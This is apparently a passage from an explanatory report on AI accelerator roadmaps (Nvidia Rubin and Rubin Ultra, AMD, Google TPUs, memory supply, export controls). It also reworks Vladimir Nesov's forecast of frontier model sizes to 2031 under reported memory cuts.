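The installed stock of chips changes more slowly than sales. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, chips sold in the past 12 months make up 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A generation that takes six months to replace its predecessor in sales would then make up about half of all the computing power its maker has sold a year after the first shipments. Its share of the computing power in use would reach half slightly later, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips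 when they are delivered, and data centres need more time to switch them on.

Allowing about a year from first shipment to mass use is therefore reasonable. Rubin would then become a common training chip in late 2027, and Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2028 if it arrived on its original schedule. Older chips stay in use alongside them. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip did.

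### Who sets the pace

Nvidia's schedule matters most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists a new product for every year from 2022 to 2027 (H100, H200, B200, B300, Rubin and Rubin Ultra), but only every second one is a new architecture. The H200 and B300 mainly added memory to the previous year's design, 76 and 50 per cent respectively, with no increase in 16-bit speed. Annual releases therefore don't imply a jump in training speed every year.

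Jensen Huang, who set this schedule, resigned as chief executive in November 2026. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that his interim successor, Colette Kress, raised the forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent. That suggests no immediate change of plan, though the forecast is better evidence about sales than about specifications.

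Software protects Nvidia's position. Most AI developers have spent years writing and tuning code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large training run to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting the slowest parts of that code. Only developers that have many engineers or expect to save a lot of money have much reason to try.

Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold to date but over 66 per cent of the computing power in use. It compares makers in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in the same unit.

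| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, last quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

These figures are estimates, and most of Epoch AI's confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from reported revenue and divides it among chip types.

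Google is Nvidia's strongest challenger. It designs TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, mostly for its own data centres, though outside customers such as Anthropic are now buying them too. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* attributes the doubling partly to a move to more powerful chips. Google may not have gained on Nvidia, because the whole market was growing too. If total shipments kept to their trend of growing 2.5-fold a year, they reached about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and Google's share was again about 22 per cent.

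AMD sells accelerators to the same customers as Nvidia and competes mainly by offering more memory per chip. Amazon designs Trainium for its own cloud, so its roadmap matters mostly to developers who rent computing power there, such as Anthropic. Huawei's Ascend chips matter mostly in China.

All of these companies except Huawei depend on the same few suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and joins the processors to their memory, a step called packaging. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 75 per cent of the total revenue of companies that only make chips for others, according to Counterpoint figures in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). AI demand for its newest processes and packaging still exceeded supply.

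High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. In December of that year, a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry. Because every large chip maker buys from the same three companies, a shortage can disrupt several roadmaps at once. The memory companies also influence how much memory a chip gets, whatever its designer announced.

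### The chips compared

The table lists the makers' published peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity. A dash means that the figure is missing or that the chip does not support the format.

| Chip | Year | Memory | Bandwidth per second | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 990 | 1,980 | – |
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper) | 2023 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB | 990 | 1,980 | – |
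| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 180 GB | 8 TB | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 270 GB | 8 TB | 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 22 TB | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| AMD MI455X (as announced) | 2026 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB | – | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB | 2,300 | 4,600 | – |
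| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB | 670 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB | about 800 | – | – |

The speed gain from the H100 to Rubin depends heavily on the number format. In four years, 16-bit speed rose fourfold, or 42 per cent a year, within the 30 to 45 per cent range that the long-run data support. But 8-bit (FP8) speed rose almost ninefold, or 72 per cent a year. Nvidia gave Rubin much more hardware for short formats than for 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer who can train in FP8 gains twice as much from the upgrade as one who cannot.

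Memory per chip rose 3.6-fold, but Rubin has only 7 per cent more than the B300. AMD's MI455X has 50 per cent more memory than Rubin, so looking only at Nvidia's chips would understate how much buyers can get, provided AMD can secure enough memory to make the MI455X in volume.

Comparing single chips also understates what makers can achieve by linking weaker chips into larger groups. Google connects up to 9,216 TPU v7 chips in one system, and Huawei sells a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. These systems can hold and train very large models, although Huawei's system uses far more electricity for the same amount of computation.

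### The Rubin Ultra case

Rubin Ultra was the next large step on Nvidia's roadmap, and the 2026 reports about it show how much a plan can change before the chip ships.

In March 2026, Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra boards at its GTC conference. heise online's *Kyber Rack* describes a package with four compute dies of 800 square millimetres each, twice as many as Rubin, and 16 stacks of HBM4E memory totalling 1 TB. Nvidia planned to sell it from the second half of 2027 in a new rack called Kyber, which holds 144 packages. The GPU positions on the boards were covered, and heise online presumed that no finished samples existed yet.

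In June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die design. Schilling, in *Probleme beim Packaging*, attributed the decision to packaging problems. Large packages are hard to make because they warp as they heat up, and one bad connection can ruin several expensive dies along with their memory.

In July, SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack would be delayed to 2028. In *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, James (2026) attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the rack's parts without cables. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap rack after customers objected, which left it without a proven way to link more Rubin Ultra chips than its current rack holds. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the delay, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

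In August, the market researcher TrendForce and The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory. Three people with direct knowledge told The Information that there were at least three test versions and that Nvidia might not be able to get enough memory for the original design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* gives the sizes as 192 and 256 GB, and says some versions use fewer stacks and the older HBM4 instead of HBM4E. SemiAnalysis also reported 192 GB, which is a third less than ordinary Rubin has.

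In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight.

**November.** Nvidia said that its roadmap was on track and that ordinary Rubin had shipped.

Nvidia has therefore confirmed the March design and ordinary Rubin's shipment, but by early December it had not publicly confirmed the cancellation, the delay or any of the smaller memory sizes, or published a final specification for Rubin Ultra. Several of the news stories repeat the same two or three original reports, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Still, SemiAnalysis and The Information had separate accounts of a memory cut, and the figures in the September report are consistent with them. Ordinary Rubin has 288 GB of memory, in eight stacks of 12 dies with 3 GB per die. With eight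 dies per stack instead of 12, the total would be exactly 192 GB.

| Design | Compute dies | Memory | Memory per compute die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 2 | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, as shown in March 2026 | 4 | 1,000 GB | 250 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, larger test version | 2, if the June report is right | 256 GB | 128 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, smaller test version | 2, if the June report is right | 192 GB | 96 GB |

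The 1 TB figure is now a poor basis for a forecast. Nvidia's memory per GPU would grow 66 per cent a year from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin Ultra in 2027 if Rubin Ultra had 1 TB, but 19 per cent a year if it had 192 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, one package would hold about 12 billion parameters during training with 192 GB, compared with more than 60 billion with 1 TB.

Such a cut would make sense for Nvidia because shorter stacks need 64 memory dies per GPU instead of 96, so the same supply of dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. Bandwidth need not fall, because a stack has the same number of data lines whatever its height. Total memory across all the GPUs would stay the same, while their total arithmetic capacity would rise by 50%. That could help customers training a dense model on thousands of GPUs, where arithmetic is usually the tighter limit. Customers with one server or rack would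 be worse off, as would anyone serving a very large model. Li (2026) notes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud companies and AI developers may have to reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs.

Peak FLOP/s can rise while memory per chip falls, so a forecaster should project peak FLOP/s, memory and bandwidth separately. For a chip that has not shipped, the safest approach is to run the forecast twice, once with the announced specification and once with the lowest credible reported one.

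Nvidia had planned to use cheap GDDR7 memory in Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts. In September 2026, Schilling reported in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that the chip would instead arrive in early 2027 with HBM4. If so, it will draw on the same scarce memory supply as the training chips.

### Correcting the headline figures

Even when a chip ships exactly as planned, the speed in its announcement is seldom the speed at which it trains models.

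Number formats cause the largest errors in reading these roadmaps. Rubin's headline speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s is for running finished models in FP4. Nvidia's figure for training in FP4 is 35,000 trillion, and in 16-bit format the same chip reaches 4,000 trillion. The best correction is to compare chips in one format that developers already use for training. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it believes the major laboratories now widely train in it. FP4 will matter more later. Epoch AI found that new formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use, and Nvidia's first GPUs with FP4 came out in 2024.

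Speeds quoted with sparsity are twice those available for ordinary training. Nvidia's data sheets for the H100, for example, give almost 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity, which means almost 2,000 trillion for ordinary training.

Nvidia has also changed what it counts as a GPU. It counted a Blackwell package, which has two dies, as one GPU until March 2025, when Huang announced that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Nvidia then began counting dies, so the planned Rubin rack with 72 packages became the NVL144. In 2026 it went back to counting packages, so the same rack is now the NVL72, and NVL144 refers to the Kyber rack, with 144 packages of Rubin Ultra. Anyone who mixes sources from the two years could confuse the two racks, although the Kyber rack was to have four times as many dies. Counting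 packages and noting the number of dies in each avoids this confusion.

Comparisons between racks combine all these changes. Wccftech reported in 2025 that the Rubin Ultra rack would be 14 times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra rack. The new rack was to have twice as many packages with twice as many dies in each, or four times as many dies in total. Each die would therefore be only 3.5 times as fast, and the rest of the gain would come from the additional dies, which customers would have to buy and power.

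Memory totals can mislead in the same way, because Nvidia's "fast memory" includes the CPUs' ordinary memory as well as the GPUs' HBM.

| Headline | What raises it | Figure to use |
|---|---|---|
| H100: 4,000 trillion FLOP/s | Sparsity | 1,980 trillion in FP8 |
| Rubin: 50,000 trillion FLOP/s | FP4, for running models only | 17,500 trillion in FP8 |
| Rubin NVL144 (2025 name) | Dies counted as GPUs | 72 GPUs |
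| Rubin rack: 75 TB of fast memory | Includes CPU memory | 20.7 TB of HBM |
| Rubin Ultra rack: 14 times Blackwell Ultra | Twice the packages, twice the dies in each | 3.5 times per die |

Some claims are about tasks other than training. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell. Its 8-bit speed is about four times Blackwell's and its bandwidth nearly three times. These gains are all well below tenfold, so the gain in agentic performance must include improvements in software or in the links between chips, or come from a test that suits the new design.

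That does not make the claim false. A model working as an agent generates long stretches of text, and its speed depends on memory and links as much as on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. But a forecast of training compute should use the 8-bit figure, since most of training is arithmetic that keeps the processor busy, though reinforcement learning is a partial exception.

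After these corrections, the result is still a peak speed, so a forecaster has to allow for utilisation as well.

### Hardware differs by country

US export controls prevent developers in China from freely buying the chips on Nvidia's roadmap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then partly loosened them later that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a seller that wants a licence to export the more powerful H200 has to show that the sale will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. That could be hard to show while memory and packaging are in short supply.

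The controls also cover HBM and the machines that make advanced chips, so Huawei cannot use TSMC and has to rely on a separate, less advanced supply chain. Huawei has still grown quickly. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites IDC figures, reported by Reuters, that put Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 per cent. Nvidia's shipments there had fallen 44 per cent in a year, to 678,000, while Huawei's had risen to 572,000. These figures count chips of very different speeds as equal, so they are a poor guide to who supplies most of the computing power.

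Epoch AI estimates that, measured by computing power, about 72 per cent of the AI chips sold since 2022 have gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The gap is wider at the largest sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Smuggling makes China's total AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the total. A projection for Chinese developers therefore needs Huawei's roadmap, an assumption about future licences and a wide range for smuggled chips. A projection for American developers can start from the products that Nvidia, Google and AMD have announced.

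## A forecast to 2031, worked through and rechecked

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the online forum LessWrong, has used chip projections to forecast parameter counts. Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* (2026) puts the largest models at 10 trillion total parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion (1,400 trillion) in 2031. The 2031 figure is 500 times the size of Kimi K3. The post was online by 23 June 2026, before the July and August reports about the Kyber rack and Rubin Ultra's memory.

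For each year, Nesov estimates the best model size for a leading company's training compute and the largest model that year's hardware could serve to users at a good speed. The forecast size is the smaller of the two.

### The compute one company can use

Nesov assumes that a run lasts three months (about 7.9 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, and that developers have trained in FP8 since 2024. Training compute is then

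C = dies × peak FLOP/s per die × 0.4 × 7.9 million

For 2026, the hardware is 200,000 H100s at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For 2028, the hardware is 2.4 million Blackwell dies at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, which gives 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, rounded to 2 × 10²⁸. The FP8 assumption is reasonable for 2028 but probably generous for 2024 and 2025, when developers had only begun to train very large models in FP8.

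Nesov bases the chip counts on estimates of electrical power. Nesov estimates that each leading company has 1 to 2 gigawatts of its own computing power at the end of 2025, 3 to 4 at the end of 2026 and 10 at the end of 2027, and assigns roughly a third or less of that to one training run. The later totals (17, 28 and 40 gigawatts at the end of 2028, 2029 and 2030) follow a SemiAnalysis estimate of the world's AI computing power. A reader pointed out that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had estimated 5 or 6 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2026. Nesov replied that this figure included other companies' clouds serving Anthropic's models, and that the 3 to 4 gigawatts came from "multiple less-specific clues and interpolation".

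Epoch AI's data support the forecast's compute figures up to 2028. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 6 × 10²⁶ in the forecast. The largest data centre in its records could do about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of FP8 training in three months, more than the 6 × 10²⁷ forecast for 2027. The Meta site due by January 2028 could do about 2.4 × 10²⁸ in the same time. A developer would have to use a whole site for one run, but the sites exist or are under construction. From 2026 to 2031, compute in the forecast grows 2.8-fold a year, well below the average of fivefold a year since 2020.

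### Two years in full

Nesov starts from the roughly 40 training tokens per active parameter that Meta found best for a dense model. A January 2025 paper on mixtures of experts suggests using three times as many when the ratio of total to active parameters is 8, and six times as many when it is 30. Nesov therefore uses 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter, respectively.

For 2026, at a ratio of 8, the square-root rule gives:

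- Active parameters: √(1.3 × 10²⁷ ÷ (6 × 120)) = 1.3 trillion
- Training tokens: 120 × 1.3 trillion = 160 trillion
- Total parameters: 8 × 1.3 trillion = 10 trillion

Nesov assumes that a developer has 200 trillion tokens of unique data, perhaps half of it text, so there is enough for this model. In 2028 there isn't. At a ratio of 30, the calculation begins the same way:

- Active parameters: √(2 × 10²⁸ ÷ (6 × 240)) = 3.7 trillion
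- Training tokens wanted: 240 × 3.7 trillion = 900 trillion, or 4.5 times the supply

The forecast splits this shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model. Since √4.5 is 2.1, the developer makes 2.1 passes over the data and trains 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion. Multiplying by 30 gives 240 trillion total parameters. This still uses the same compute, because 6 × 7.9 trillion parameters × 420 trillion tokens is 2 × 10²⁸.

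Combining these steps gives one formula for any year with a data shortage, where U is the number of unique tokens and r the number of tokens wanted per active parameter:

N = C^(3/4) ÷ (6^(3/4) × r^(1/4) × U^(1/2))

Active parameters now grow with the three-quarter power of compute instead of the square root, so 100 times the compute gives 32 times the parameters instead of 10.

### The serving ceiling

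To produce a token, chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and Nesov derives a limit on total parameters from this. Nesov assumes that half of a system's memory holds weights in FP4, that the other half holds users' stored context, and that speculative decoding triples the speed. If each user must get at least 80 tokens a second, counting only the time spent reading memory, one pass through the model can take at most 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds.

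A model too large for one rack can be spread over a chain of n racks, each holding some of the layers, and every request goes through the racks in turn. Let t be the time a chip needs to read its whole memory. In each rack, reading the weights takes t/2. The chips also read the context of the requests currently in that rack, which is only 1/n of all the context, and this takes t/2n. For the whole chain, the time is

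n × (t/2 + t/2n) = (n + 1) × t/2

Setting this to at most 37.5 milliseconds gives n + 1 ≤ 75 ms ÷ t. The ceiling itself is simple to calculate. An FP4 weight takes half a byte and the weights fill half the memory, so a chain can hold as many parameters as it has bytes of memory:

ceiling = n × memory of one rack in bytes

Nvidia's first Blackwell rack has 13.8 TB of memory, and its chips take 24 milliseconds to read all of their memory. Since 75 ÷ 24 is 3.1, the chain can have two racks, and the ceiling is about 27 trillion parameters. The Blackwell Ultra rack has 50% more memory but the same bandwidth, so a full read takes 36 milliseconds. Only one rack fits within the time limit, and the ceiling falls to 20 trillion parameters. Ordinary Rubin takes 13 milliseconds, which allows four racks and 83 trillion parameters.

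Nesov assumed that each Rubin Ultra package has 768 GB of memory, a quarter less than Nvidia's figure of 1 TB, and that each Kyber rack has 144 packages. Four of these racks can hold 442 trillion parameters. The rule ignores network delays and the time spent on arithmetic, so users might see 60 tokens a second rather than 80.

Nesov also allows a year between a system's release and its wide use. That may be cautious for a company with one very large model to serve. Nesov writes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that a meaningful part of a new system's installation usually comes online several months to a year before the bulk of it.

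### The forecast year by year

For each year, the table shows the size that training compute would favour and the ceiling. The ratio between the two is about 8 up to 2027 and 30 from 2028.

| Year | Power for the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Serving ceiling | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion | About equal |
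| 2024 | 50 MW | 2 × 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion | Serving |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 6 × 10²⁶ | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion | Compute |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion | Compute |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion | Compute |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion | Compute |
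| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion | Compute |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion | Compute |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | At least 2,900 trillion | Compute |

In 2027 the ceiling still rules out a ratio of 30, because such a model would have 96 trillion parameters and the racks could serve only 83 trillion. Most of the jump from 30 trillion parameters to 240 trillion a year later comes from removing that restriction.

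Better chips account for little of the growth. Before rounding, total parameters rise about 130-fold from 2026 to 2031. More compute contributes a factor of 13 by the square-root rule, the higher ratio contributes 2.7 after allowing for the extra data it needs, and the data shortage contributes 3.9. Compute rises because there are 25 times as many dies, each seven times as fast. If the number of dies, the ratio and the data per parameter all stayed fixed, the faster dies would make the model only 2.6 times larger. The sevenfold gain includes a guess about the speed of Feynman, which Nvidia has not published.

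A model with 24 times as many parameters does not represent 24 times the progress. By Nesov's estimate, the 2028 model uses 15 times the compute of the 2026 model. The higher ratio doubles the effective compute, but the data shortage offsets some of that gain, leaving perhaps 20 times as much. If everything grew in proportion, a model 24 times larger would need 576 times the compute.

### Rerunning 2028 with less memory

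The reports about Rubin Ultra change the ceiling for 2028. The rerun here is this reference's own calculation, using Nesov's rule.

The 192 GB version that Tom's Hardware described would be consistent with eight stacks of eight dies, with 24 GB in each stack. Each stack in the ordinary Rubin was supposed to deliver 2.75 TB a second, and at that rate reading a 24 GB stack takes 8.7 milliseconds. Since 75 ÷ 8.7 is 8.6, the chain can have seven racks. With 72 packages, a rack holds 13.8 TB, and the ceiling is 7 × 13.8 = 97 trillion parameters. With 144 packages, the ceiling is 193 trillion. Both are below the forecast 240 trillion.

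Nvidia has since lowered ordinary Rubin's bandwidth from 22 TB a second to 19.2, or 2.4 TB a second for each stack, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. TechRadar called the change a quiet edit to the specification sheet (Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). Ordinary Rubin's ceiling stays at 83 trillion, but a full read now takes 15 milliseconds, so four racks use up the whole time limit. If Rubin Ultra's stacks are no faster than this, its ceiling drops again.

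| Rubin Ultra memory | Time to read a stack | Racks in the chain | Ceiling, 72 packages per rack | Ceiling, 144 packages per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 GB, as Nesov assumed | 13 ms | 4 | 221 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 256 GB, if eight HBM4E stacks | 8.9 ms | 7 | 129 trillion | 258 trillion |
| 192 GB, HBM4 at 2.75 TB/s a stack | 8.7 ms | 7 | 97 trillion | 193 trillion |
| 192 GB, HBM4 at 2.4 TB/s a stack | 10 ms | 6 | 83 trillion | 166 trillion |

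The forecast depends as much on the larger rack as on the memory. Even with 768 GB per package, racks of 72 packages could not quite serve the forecast model. James reported that Kyber would slip to 2028. Allowing a year for installation, it would not be in wide use until 2029, so the 72-package column is the better guide to 2028.

Writing the time to read a rack's memory as its capacity M divided by its bandwidth B shows what matters here:

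n × M ≤ (0.075 seconds × B) − M

By this rule, more memory bandwidth raises the ceiling on model size, while more capacity at the same bandwidth slightly lowers it. The shorter stacks that Wang reported therefore do little to lower the ceiling. It falls because each package has half as many stacks, the stacks are slower, and each rack holds fewer packages. Shorter stacks do make serving more awkward, since a model needs more racks. A 240-trillion-parameter model would fill three of the Kyber racks that Nesov assumed, but 18 racks of 72 packages with 192 GB each.

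Memory would hardly constrain training. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 3.8 million GB, about 2 per cent of the total memory of the Blackwell chips that train it in the forecast.

A developer facing the lower ceiling would probably choose a lower ratio of total to active parameters. At a ratio of 8, the same compute and data give 9.4 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters, which fits under every ceiling in the table. Total size falls by two-thirds, but by Nesov's estimate of the higher ratio's benefit, the developer loses at most a factor of two in effective compute. Each token would also take about a fifth more arithmetic.

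### What could restore the higher figure

The simplest remedy is to serve the model more slowly. At 36 tokens a second, a chain of 18 racks meets the time limit and the 240-trillion-parameter model fits, even with 192 GB packages in the smaller rack. Many users would accept that speed for difficult questions, though it would slow down agents and reinforcement learning. Better speculative decoding that sped up generation fourfold instead of threefold would also help, raising the two ceilings for 192 GB packages from 97 and 193 trillion parameters to 138 and 276 trillion.

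AMD's MI455X chips are an alternative to Nvidia's Rubin, but they support smaller models than their memory suggests. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* reports that Nvidia raised Rubin's bandwidth in January 2026 to beat the MI455X. After the autumn cut, AMD's announced 19.6 TB a second is slightly ahead again. But reading each chip's 432 GB at that rate takes 22 milliseconds, so only two racks can form a chain. With 72 chips in each rack, the ceiling is 62 trillion parameters.

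Google's TPUs could support much larger models because Google links so many of them. The TPU v7 takes 26 milliseconds to read its memory, which rules out chaining, but one system can have 9,216 chips. A model with 240 trillion parameters would need about 2,500 of them in FP8, since the chip has no FP4 mode. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that the Kyber delay would leave OpenAI unable to match the largest models of Google and Anthropic until Feynman arrives. The numbers partly support this, but the conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI could serve its models more slowly or use a lower ratio, and thousands of TPUs cannot exchange data as quickly as the 72 chips in a rack.

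Another reader asked about spreading a layer's experts over several systems, as DeepSeek does when it serves V3. Nesov accepts that this is possible and calls the ceilings soft, but questions whether the extra parameters would be worth the trouble. Nesov also questions the speed, since each token would have to cross the slower links between systems twice per layer.

If Feynman arrives on time, Nesov expects systems of eight linked Kyber racks, with a 2029 ceiling of 1,700 trillion, well above the 650 trillion in the forecast. But the memory, bandwidth and number of dies per rack are all guesses, and the design builds on a rack that Nvidia has not yet shipped. If Feynman slips by a year, the 2029 ceiling is the one in the table's 144-package column, far below 650 trillion.

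### The weakest premises

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them carry the 2028 figure.

| Change | Total parameters in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 240 trillion |
| Twice as many tokens wanted per active parameter | 200 trillion |
| Twice as much unique data | 170 trillion |
| Half the training compute | 140 trillion |
| Developer meets the whole shortfall by repeating data | 110 trillion |
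| Ratio of 8 and 120 tokens per active parameter | 75 trillion |
| Developer meets the whole shortfall by adding parameters | 500 trillion |
| Nine-month run | 540 trillion |

Readers argued most about the choice of scaling law, though it turns out to affect the forecast least. One reader proposed replacing the Chinchilla approach with Farseer, a newer law in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. Nesov replied that Farseer is based on experiments of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and preferred to hold measured ratios constant. The reader conceded that a Chinchilla-style curve explains 99.17 per cent of the variation in Farseer's data, but found systematic errors at both ends of the range, with odds of about one in 500 million that they were due to chance.

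That is a fair reason to doubt that the ratio will stay constant over a further 70-million-fold increase in compute. But once data is short, the parameter count falls only with the fourth root of the ratio. If the best ratio were four times higher by 2031, the model would still have about 1,000 trillion parameters instead of 1,400 trillion. Training it would take 5.4 passes over the data, slightly more than the four or five for which Nesov considers the splitting rule plausible.

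In Ludziejewski and colleagues' fit, the multiplier for mixtures of experts shrinks from 6.5 to 2.3 as compute grows. Using 2.3 instead of six would make the 2028 model about a quarter larger, because the same fourth root limits the effect.

The data stock is harder to estimate. *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier forecast by Nesov, puts Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, at about 240 trillion tokens before filtering, counting only pages collected before 2023. So 200 trillion tokens is plausible for usable data of all kinds. A reader objected that frontier laboratories might have far more, including images, video and code gathered from subsidised users. The reader also noted that a token of code reduces a model's error only about half as much as a token of ordinary language, so more tokens might not mean more useful data.

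How a developer responds to the shortage matters more than its exact size. Nesov says only that a May 2026 paper "can be taken to vaguely suggest" an equal split. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new text. Repetition alone would require 4.5 passes in 2028, so 110 trillion parameters is at least as defensible as 240 trillion. By 2031 it would require 15 passes, so some growth in parameters is more plausible by then.

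The ratio of 30 has the largest effect. Nesov argues for it on the grounds that the cost of serving a token depends on active parameters and stored context, so developers can add total parameters at little extra cost until the model strains the capacity of their racks. In the January 2025 paper, a model with a ratio of 8 matches a dense model trained with three times the compute, and a ratio of 30 matches one trained with six times, with no sign of a limit. A sceptical reader replied that the absence of a limit could be trivial, because with unlimited data a model could become a giant lookup table.

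Nesov agrees that higher ratios need more data and therefore help less when data is scarce, yet the forecast raises the ratio in 2028, after the shortage has begun. For the same reason, the reader who had argued for high ratios became more open to lower ones in the largest models. A ratio between 8 and 30 would give the 2028 model between 75 and 240 trillion parameters.

All of this relies on guessed model sizes, because the makers have not published the real ones. Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters, partly because it costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6. Prices are weak evidence about size because they include profit margins, which Nesov puts at perhaps 70 per cent or more.

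The guess allows a rough test of whether anyone would buy the 2028 model. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens. The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters, but arithmetic costs about 1.8 times as much on Blackwell as on Rubin, so the new model should cost 3.3 times as much to run as Mythos 5. That suggests prices of $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, which are high but not absurd for work that would otherwise take an expert hours.

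### How earlier forecasts did

*The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, January 2023) estimated that dense models trained at Chinchilla's ratio would reach a practical limit between 1 and 10 trillion parameters on the hardware of the time. Training a 1-trillion-parameter model would cost about $300 million and take three months on 100,000 A100s. A 10-trillion-parameter model would also need ten times as much text, so training it would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years on a million A100s.

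The arithmetic was sound, and the limit held in one sense, since the largest dense model in the Epoch AI data quoted earlier is Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. By 2025, however, hardware was no longer the reason. Grok 4's estimated compute would have been enough to train a dense model with 2 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but developers had moved to mixtures of experts. Patel had expected new techniques to overcome the limit, and the article's subtitle named GPT-4 as the model that would do it.

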